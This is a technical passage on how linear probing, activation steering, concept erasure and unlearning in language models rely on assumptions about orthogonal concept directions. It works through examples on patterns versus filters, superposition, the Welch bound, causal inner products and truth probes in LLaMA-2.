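# Orthogonality Assumptions in Linear Probing, Activation Steering, Concept Erasure and Unlearning

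## Concept directions and what it means for them to be orthogonal

Researchers use linear probing, concept erasure, activation steering and machine unlearning to read, remove or change what a language model represents. For example, they check whether a model internally treats a statement as false, remove information about gender, make a model refuse more or fewer requests, or delete dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors, and many assume that the directions for different concepts are orthogonal, or at right angles. Researchers hope this lets them measure or alter one concept without affecting the others, but they often expect orthogonality to guarantee more than it does.

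### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's current vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that vector. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and an *activation* is its value for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

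Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and concepts might combine by addition too. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, informally state the *linear representation hypothesis* as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its representation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by writing an activation h as a sum of vectors, one for each concept the text expresses. A *concept direction* is a vector taken to represent one concept in such a sum.

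The linear representation hypothesis is popular but loosely defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025 alone. They separate a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached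 99% when they classified the same stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

The hypothesis doesn't specify the angles between directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) points out that concepts can be represented linearly without each having its own orthogonal direction, and that if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (*superposition*), some of their directions can't be orthogonal to each other.

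Four operations depend on these directions. Linear probing fits a vector w to labelled activations and uses its inner product with an activation as a score for a concept. Erasure by projection subtracts from each activation its component along a concept direction. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Unlearning changes the model's weights to remove what it learned from a *forget set* of data while preserving its behaviour on a *retain set*.

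### Inner products and angles

The *inner product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, so u and v both have length 1. *Cosine similarity* is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For u and v it is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Two vectors are *orthogonal* when their inner product is zero.

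All of this uses the Euclidean inner product. Two vectors that are orthogonal under it may not be orthogonal under another inner product, such as the "causal" one that Park and colleagues propose.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical statement of the assumption, that two features are "entangled" if their directions are not orthogonal and can change independently only if the inner product of those directions is zero. This infers how a model behaves from a fact about two vectors. The inference often brings in a third idea as an intermediate step, that the features are uncorrelated in the data.

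Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles at a given layer, under a given inner product. Two concepts are uncorrelated in a collection of texts when knowing that a text has one concept tells us nothing, on average, about how much of the other it has. *Functional independence* is a property of the model's computation. It holds when changing one concept inside the model leaves the other concept's representation, and the behaviour that depends on it, unchanged.

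A small example pulls them apart. Park and colleagues mention the possibility that French text might be disproportionately about men. Suppose that a model with two-dimensional activations stores language along (1, 0), with +1 for French and −1 for English, and gender along (0, 1), with +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The directions are orthogonal. Now take 100 texts:

| | About a man | About a woman |
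|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 10 |
| English | 10 | 40 |

The two labels agree in 80 texts and disagree in 20, which gives a correlation of 0.6. This is consistent with a cosine of 0 between the model's two concept directions, but it can affect estimates of those directions. A common way to estimate a concept direction is the *mean difference*, the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. The French texts here average (1, 0.6) and the English ones (−1, −0.6), so the mean difference is (2, 1.2). Its cosine with the gender direction is about 0.51 rather than 0 because the labels are correlated in these texts.

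Functional independence can fail in the same model. If the next layer adds half of the language coordinate to the gender coordinate, changing a text's language coordinate from −1 to +1 raises its gender coordinate by 1, one layer later. The angle between the two directions doesn't show this effect. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) notes that orthogonality removes interference when one reads a direction by an inner product, but implies neither statistical independence in the data nor causal independence inside the model. Experiments on refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) support this, since removing one direction weakened another that was orthogonal to it.

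Part of the confusion probably comes from statistics, where correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Whitney's *Cartesian Statistics* describes this geometry, in which a sample is a vector with one dimension per observation. For the 100 texts above, the language labels form a vector of 100 numbers, the gender labels form another, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Activation space instead has one dimension for each number in an activation, so the angle between two concept directions is a different quantity. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows both quantities for a dataset of celebrity photographs, with the correlations between attributes across the photos in one panel and the cosines between the attributes' directions in another.

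### The two-concept example

The French texts had orthogonal directions and correlated concepts. The reverse case is more useful for studying the four operations, because it isolates what overlap does on its own. Keep u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and let every activation be

h = a·u + b·v = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b).

The coefficient a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the coefficient b is an independent standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). For example, a could represent whether a statement is true, and b how formal its wording is. Truth and formality are then uncorrelated, but their directions have a cosine of 0.6.

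Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5, so that h = (1.3, 0.4). Using the inner product of h with u to recover a gives 1.3 instead of 1, and using the inner product with v to recover b gives 1.1 instead of 0.5. In general, u·h = a + 0.6b and v·h = b + 0.6a. The unwanted term, which Svozil calls *cross-talk*, is the other coefficient times the cosine of the angle between u and v.

### Patterns and filters

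The cross-talk disappears if we use one vector to represent a signal and another to extract it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A *pattern* is the direction in which the measurements move when a signal changes. A *filter* is the set of weights that extracts the signal from the measurements and cancels everything else. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second channel. Someone who read the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly locate the signal in the second channel too. Haufe and colleagues are concerned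 about a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut.

In the two-concept example the patterns are u and v. The filters are f = (1, −0.75) for a and g = (0, 1.25) for b. Four inner products check this:

- f·u = 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1
- f·v = 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0
- g·u = 0 × 1 + 1.25 × 0 = 0
- g·v = 0 × 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

So f·h = a and g·h = b for every activation. For example, when h = (1.3, 0.4), f·h = 1.3 − 0.3 = 1 and g·h = 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, which match the values of a and b.

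Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula for computing patterns from filters. When the extracted signals are uncorrelated, each pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the data times its filter. Here the two coordinates of h have variances 1.36 and 0.64 and covariance 0.48. Multiplying the covariance matrix by f gives (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is u, and multiplying it by g gives v. A trained probe is something like a filter, so the formula can be used with the data to find the corresponding pattern.

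When do filter and pattern point the same way? The filter f has to be orthogonal to v, or it would pick up b. If f is a multiple of u, then u must itself be orthogonal to v. Conversely, if u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, u returns 1 on itself and 0 on v, which is all that the filter for a has to do. So the two coincide in direction exactly when the patterns are orthogonal. For two unit patterns in a plane, with cosine c between them, the cosine between a pattern and its own filter is √(1 − c²), and the filter's length is 1/√(1 − c²):

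| Cosine between the two patterns | Cosine between a pattern and its filter | Length of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |

A modest overlap between two concepts has little effect. At an overlap of 0.9, however, the filter is closer to perpendicular than parallel to its pattern, and its extra length more than doubles any noise along its direction.

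Filters give reason to doubt the claim that only orthogonal features can change independently. Adding t·u to h gives the new activation (a + t)·u + b·v. The coefficient b is unchanged, and g still returns it exactly, but the inner product with v increases by 0.6t. Whether formality "changed" therefore depends on how the rest of the model reads it. The addition would affect a later layer that uses v but not one that uses g, and the angle between u and v does not determine which the model uses.

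Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction for language models, calling the pattern a "representation vector" and the filter a "probe vector". For linear reading to work, each concept's filter must be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' patterns, but the patterns can be far from orthogonal to one another. To show this, Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large shared vector to every pattern, and add a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every filter. A four-dimensional version has patterns (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0) and filters (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3). The patterns have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own filter, yet each filter returns 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the other. The filters would give the same readings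 without their fourth entry, so the construction proves that linear reading permits this geometry but isn't evidence that real models have it. Garg and colleagues also prove that this geometry is impossible if every pattern and filter must have length one and the reading must be exact. Two unit vectors have an inner product of 1 only if they are the same vector, so each concept's pattern must equal its filter, and the patterns of different concepts must then be orthogonal.

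Filters and patterns also differ in real models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, each into a separate run of the same model that had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. The probe weights did not, in general, point along the difference between the two classes of activations, because a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they built their interventions from class means instead.

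## Why concept directions overlap and how the angle is measured

Two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are almost orthogonal. We can choose coordinates so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, which makes their cosine equal to the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore 1/√d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees.

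Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which form about five billion pairs, fewer than one pair on average has a cosine beyond ±0.1. This is the strongest argument for treating different concepts as orthogonal. If training scattered concept directions at random, methods that assume right angles would make only small errors for any one pair. But a cosine of 0.02 between two concept directions is then weak evidence that a model represents the concepts separately, because random directions usually have cosines about that small.

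### Superposition

Language models probably represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it, replacing negative values with zero in the last step. When the features were often active, the networks represented only the most important ones, in orthogonal directions. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero most of the time, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so some of the directions overlapped.

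A one-dimensional example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 0 or 1, and we store them as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Their directions are opposite, with a cosine of −1. We can reconstruct f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h). Both reconstructions are correct unless both features are active, in which case h = 0 and both are reconstructed as 0. If each feature is active in 5% of texts, independently of the other, this happens in one text in 400. The scheme depends on setting negative values to zero, because a purely linear readout of f₂ would return −1 whenever only f₁ was active.

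Features that seldom occur together suit this arrangement even better, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed anti-correlated features in opposite directions. Correlated features would often interfere with each other if they overlapped, so the networks placed them in orthogonal directions when there was room, and close together, with a positive cosine, when there wasn't.

### How much overlap crowding forces

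The *Welch bound*, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, gives a minimum for the overlap. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair has a cosine whose absolute value is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The proof uses the n × n matrix of all the cosines, which has ones on its diagonal. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. They add up to n, so their squares add up to at least n²/d, and reach that minimum only when all d of them are equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives an average squared cosine of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), so the largest squared cosine must be at least that large too.

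| Vectors (n) | Dimensions (d) | Some pair has a cosine of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 |

Three lines in a plane, 60 degrees apart, reach the first value. In 4,096 dimensions, the bound levels off at 1/√d, the typical cosine between random vectors. An extremely large number of concepts would force larger cosines, but for 100,000 concepts, random placement keeps the cosine between nearly every pair below 0.1.

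Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose a text expresses 100 other concepts with strength 1, and each has a cosine of 1/64 or −1/64 with the direction a probe reads. If the signs are random, the total cross-talk is typically √100/64, or about 0.16. If all the signs agree, it is 100/64, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal of 1 from the concept the probe is meant to detect.

So a lack of space doesn't explain a cosine of 0.3 or 0.6 between two concept directions in a model of this size. The overlap must have another cause, such as shared meaning or a correlation in the training data. It may also be an artefact of estimation, as with the French texts that were mostly about men.

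### How correlated data arrange directions

In the one-dimensional example, the network used overlapping directions despite the interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can also help. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and both are represented by vectors of length 1/√2 in the same direction. Reading the first feature then gives ½f from that feature and ½f of interference from the second, which add up to the correct value, f. Two orthogonal unit vectors would also give the correct value, but they need a second dimension and twice the total squared weight. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the overlapping solution.

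To test this, Prieto and colleagues first trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle that followed the correlations. With six to ten, the directions formed opposite pairs like the one in the example above, and with 12 they were all orthogonal. The researchers then used real text, recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia. Networks with 200 dimensions grouped the words by meaning. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the direction for "Christmas" aligned with the direction for "December", so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other.

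These experiments used small reconstruction networks, and language models are trained for other objectives, but the results suggest that overlap is selective. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this by measuring the cosine between every pair of classes in ten separately trained models and correlating those cosines between models. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between models was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when they were all correlated. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. Correlations in the data therefore mostly determined which classes overlapped, which was largely a matter of chance without them.

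Overlaps that follow the data occur between concepts that appear together, such as two kinds of dangerous knowledge or a harmful topic and a related harmless one. These overlaps can be large, which makes it harder to change one concept without affecting related ones. Random overlaps would be less of a problem because they would be tiny and mostly between unrelated concepts.

### The causal inner product

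All of these cosines use the Euclidean inner product, but Park and colleagues question whether anything about a language model justifies this choice. A language model has an *output vector* for each token in its vocabulary, and the probability that a token comes next is proportional to the exponential of the inner product between its output vector and the final layer's activation. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, which stay the same if every output vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A.

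The angles between output vectors do change. Suppose two concepts have directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) among the output vectors, and let the rows of A be the two filters from the earlier example, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Then A sends u to (1, 0) and v to (0, 1). Their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0, although the model behaves exactly as before. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) measures the same effect in a network trained on small photographs. The network computed the same function throughout, but the more unevenly a change of coordinates stretched the space, the more the cosines changed and the fewer nearest neighbours stayed the same.

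Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on how concepts relate in meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The contrasts English–French and English–Russian don't, because a word's language can't vary along both independently. A *causal inner product* is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Orthogonality is part of this definition, but it takes evidence to show that a single inner product can achieve it for many concepts at once.

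Finding it concept by concept would take thousands of well-estimated directions. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They apply the assumption to the vocabulary rather than to running text, where such correlations may well exist. It leads to the formula

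⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where γ is the output vector of a random token and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors. Taking this inner product is the same as whitening the output vectors and then using the Euclidean one. The derivation leaves d scale factors undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a principled reason.

In the two-concept example, suppose each output vector is a·u + b·v, where a and b are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and have variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the same as in the earlier example, and its inverse maps u to the filter (1, −0.75) and v to the filter (0, 1.25). The causal inner product of u and v is therefore the Euclidean inner product of (1, 0) and (0, 1.25), which is 0. If a and b instead had a correlation of 0.5 across the vocabulary, the causal cosine would be −0.5, whatever the Euclidean angle between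 u and v. In this example the causal cosine depends only on how the concepts correlate in the vocabulary, so u and v are orthogonal under the causal inner product exactly when the concepts are uncorrelated.

Park and colleagues prove a limited form of functional independence. Given a causal inner product, adding Cov(γ)⁻¹ times a concept's direction to the final activation makes that concept more probable without affecting causally separable ones. In the example, adding the filter (1, −0.75) raises the activation's inner product with u by 1 without changing its inner product with v. The guarantee holds because the only step after the final activation is the comparison with output vectors. It doesn't extend to earlier layers, because the layers after them can mix the concepts again.

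### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096-dimensional representations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They estimated directions for 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages, by averaging the differences between output vectors of word pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Under the causal inner product, most of the directions were nearly orthogonal, while those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, overlapped. Some concepts of different kinds also overlapped. For example, capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules and German capitalises all nouns.

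The Euclidean inner product did surprisingly well on the same model. Most causally separable concepts were also orthogonal under it, and whitening mattered for only some of the 27 concepts. For example, the direction from common to rare words had large Euclidean inner products with many unrelated concepts, which whitening greatly reduced. Whitening also revealed an overlap between English–French and French–German that the Euclidean inner product had missed. On Gemma-2B, however, the Euclidean inner products showed no sensible pattern, while the causal ones still did. The same cosine calculation may therefore be informative in one model but tell researchers little in another.

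They also tested steering with prompts such as "Long live the". Adding the corrected gender vector to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" relative to "king". This confirms that the estimated vectors are good enough for the theorem to apply. It provides little evidence about the rest of the network, which has already run by the time the vector is added.

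### Does whitening make everything nearly orthogonal?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predicted in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for a narrow concept such as "mammal" equals the vector for the broader concept "animal" plus an orthogonal part. They found this pattern in Gemma, using hundreds of concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning.

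They also added a vector that moved final activations from "plant" towards "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so individual comparisons typically shifted up or down by about a quarter of the intended effect.

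Critics objected that the geometry would appear for almost any concepts. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, they applied the same code to emotion words and to five "nonsense" categories of random words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The nonsense categories produced the same kind of orthogonality as the animals. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values there. The critics concluded that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

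The proof of the Welch bound shows that the average squared cosine is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, and whitening makes them equal. If the whitened output vectors have about the same length, their typical cosine is therefore close to 1/√d, the lowest value possible for that many vectors. For Gemma-2B, where d is 2,048, this is 0.022. The result holds for any set of output vectors, trained or random, so we should expect a chart of whitened cosines to be mostly near zero before knowing anything about the concepts.

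Two concepts need not be orthogonal. In a reply to critics, Park pointed out that they had plotted individual joy words without estimating a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions. The cosine is probably positive because both are emotions.

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a revised version of the paper added several:

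- *A random parent.* The researchers replaced "animal" with an unrelated concept and measured the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between child and parent. If child and parent were simply orthogonal and equally long, this cosine would be −0.71. It was indeed far from 0 for random parents and close to 0 for real ones, so the general near-orthogonality of high-dimensional vectors can't explain the hierarchical result.
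- *Shuffled output vectors.* The researchers reassigned the output vectors to tokens at random, which turns "mammal" into a meaningless set of vectors inside a larger meaningless set. The cosine stayed close to 0. Nested word lists are enough to produce the pattern, and on this point the critics were right.
- *Shuffling without nesting.* The researchers estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the lists no longer nested. The real vectors stayed close to 0, and the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2.

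Only the last comparison supports Park and colleagues. It suggests that meaning contributes to the geometry, but the effect is the difference between 0 and −0.2, which is much less dramatic than a whole chart of right angles.

Even this remainder may come from the statistics of text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) observes that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often than distant ones do, with co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially as WordNet distance grows. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from that decline alone. The vectors didn't come from a language model and weren't trained to keep concepts separate, yet the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was again close to, but not exactly, 0. Nava and Wyart infer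 that the pattern needn't reflect a mechanism for handling hierarchies. For the same reason, near-orthogonality between two concepts in a real model is poor evidence that the model can change one without the other.

If whitening reveals a model's natural geometry, it should also help with practical tasks, such as transferring concept directions from one language to another. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested this in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a control matrix, which had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, beat the rotation in 51.0%, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.95). So the covariance matrix's eigenvectors contributed nothing measurable on this task. The experiment didn't test orthogonality itself, and the causal inner product could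 still be the right way to compare output vectors.

Acharya and colleagues also found that two ways of estimating a concept direction give different results. Directions estimated from activations lay mostly where the output vectors vary little, more so than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. Differences between output vectors, which they checked in four models, lay mostly where the variance is high. The formula gives low-variance components more weight than high-variance ones, so it can change angles very differently for the two kinds of direction. In the theory of Park and colleagues, the inverse covariance applies only to output vectors. Activations transform in the opposite way, so their matching inner product uses the covariance matrix itself.

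Park and colleagues also state that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an open question. This restriction matters more for safety work because researchers often probe and steer at middle layers, where no comparable argument favours one inner product. An angle reported there depends on the coordinates, which researchers usually choose by default.

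### Overlap that no inner product can remove

Changing the inner product can make any two directions orthogonal unless they lie on the same line. In d dimensions, it can make up to d linearly independent directions mutually orthogonal, but never more than d. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with three concepts that flip the sign of a point's x, y and z coordinates. The concepts are causally separable because each can change independently of the others. But if a model has to represent them in two dimensions, no causal inner product exists, because no inner product makes three directions in a plane mutually orthogonal.

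Crowding also prevents linear filters from isolating individual concepts. For example, the unit vectors p = (1, 0), q = (0.5, 0.87) and r = (−0.5, 0.87) point 0, 60 and 120 degrees from the horizontal. Because q = p + r, any linear filter that returns 0 on p and r must also return 0 on q, so none can isolate the concept that q represents. Similarly, if the difference between two activations equals q, the concept for q may have changed, or the concepts for p and r may have changed together. The difference alone can't distinguish these cases, but extra information can, such as knowing that few concepts are active at a time.

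Gao and colleagues build their hypothesis on this ambiguity. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts have orthogonal directions. The vector from a given activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and the parts of these contributions that are perpendicular to the vector must cancel. This vector forms the axis of a "cylinder" around the starting activation. A steering vector estimated from other texts will usually deviate from the axis, and they hypothesize that the direction of this deviation determines whether it helps or hinders the target concept. The size of the deviation can be predicted from the steering vector and the axis, but its effect can't, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis and respond to the same deviation in opposite ways.

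Gao and colleagues report the predicted structure throughout their experiments, which cover 100 concepts and several models. The example with three concepts in a plane is a less convincing guide to real models. It proves that some overlap is unavoidable, but the Welch bound falls from 0.5 for three vectors in two dimensions to 0.015 for 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If overlap makes steering unreliable in practice, the more likely cause is many small overlaps that add up, or a few large ones between concepts that are associated in the training data.

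## Linear probes: reading a concept and reusing the probe to steer

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly even when concept directions overlap. In the two-concept example of truth and formality, true statements have an average activation of u and false ones an average of −u, so the mean difference points exactly along u. A probe that uses u as its weights gives the score a + 0.6b, which has the wrong sign when the formality term 0.6b outweighs the truth term a. For a true statement, this requires b to be below −1.67, which happens about 5% of the time, so the probe is about 95% accurate. The filter f = (1, −0.75) returns exactly a, so it classifies every statement correctly.

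Training can therefore deal with overlap by tilting the weights away from the concept direction. The orthogonality assumption enters afterwards, when researchers take the weights to be the concept direction and, for example, add them to activations to steer the model. Suppose we want to raise a by 1. We could add the pattern u, or we could add 0.64f = (0.64, −0.48), the multiple of the filter that has the same effect on a. The two vectors change other readings of the activation differently:

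| Vector added | f·h (equals a) | g·h (equals b) | u·h | v·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Filter, (0.64, −0.48) | +1 | −0.6 | +0.64 | 0 |

Adding the pattern affects formality only for later layers that read formality with v, and adding the filter affects it only for those that read it with g. Adding a vector leaves g·h unchanged only if the vector is a multiple of u, and leaves v·h unchanged only if it is orthogonal to v. So unless u and v are orthogonal, no vector can change truth while leaving both g·h and v·h unchanged. Whether the pattern or the filter steers better depends on the rest of the model and has to be determined by experiment.

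### The Fisher discriminant and its pattern

The classic formula for a filter is the *Fisher discriminant*, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the mean difference, and the within-class covariance matrix Σ_W describes how activations vary around their class mean. Among all linear scores, this one has the largest gap between class means relative to the spread within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier does better. Under the same assumption, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, approaches this direction as the data grows.

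Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel has the same average in both classes. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. The second channel carries no information about the class on its own, but it is useful because it shares noise with the first. Including it raises the correlation between the score and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

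Their formula for recovering patterns from filters has a general version that also covers correlated scores. If the columns of a matrix W are filters, and the vector s contains the scores they produce, the patterns are the columns of

A = Σ_h W Σ_s⁻¹,

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the activations and Σ_s that of the scores. For a single probe, this gives the average change in each coordinate of the activation when the score rises by 1. Filter and pattern point the same way if the data are whitened, because Σ_h is then the identity matrix.

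Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this formula to the Fisher discriminant. If a share π of the examples has the concept, the total covariance Σ_h equals Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)(Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ.

The expression in brackets is a number, so both terms are multiples of Δμ. The Fisher discriminant's pattern is therefore the mean difference. In the two-channel example, the formula turns the filter (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

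The mean difference can still be the wrong concept direction if concepts are correlated in the data. For the 100 French and English texts, it was (2, 1.2) instead of a multiple of (1, 0). Within each language, those activations vary only in the gender coordinate. This leaves Σ_W without an inverse, but we can add a small number λ to its diagonal and calculate (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ instead. As λ shrinks, the result approaches the language direction (1, 0), which is correct. The same calculation in the two-concept example approaches the direction of f, which is the right filter but the wrong pattern. In noise-free examples like these, the two estimates recover the concept direction under different conditions:

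| | Directions orthogonal | Directions overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts uncorrelated in the data | Both the mean difference and the discriminant | Only the mean difference |
| Concepts correlated in the data | Only the discriminant | Neither |

Confusing correlation with overlap can therefore lead to the wrong fix. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the vector that separates two classes from the vector that translates an activation from one class to the other. They say that these vectors coincide if the feature of interest is uncorrelated with every other feature. But in the two-concept example, truth and formality are uncorrelated, and the vectors still differ because the truth and formality directions overlap.

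The analysis of contrast pairs suggests a way to find both the pattern and the filter. If a true and a false statement have the same formality, their activations are u + bv and −u + bv. The difference between these activations is 2u, which gives the pattern. Their sum is 2bv, and the filter has to be orthogonal to it. Real sentence pairs usually differ in more than one feature, so this method recovers both vectors less exactly.

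### Truth probes in LLaMA-2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that a probe trained with logistic regression to detect whether a model treats a statement as true misses the truth direction when, as in the two-concept example, another feature varies independently of truth but its direction overlaps with the truth direction. The paper proposes a *mass-mean probe*, which takes the mean difference as the truth direction and uses it to intervene on the model. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, the probe multiplies this direction by the inverse within-class covariance, which gives the Fisher discriminant.

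They tested the directions on LLaMA-2 models by trying to change which statements the model labelled as true. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and then a new statement, such as a claim that a Spanish word means "goat". The researchers added a vector to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured the change in the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. None of the training data involved Spanish words:

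| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
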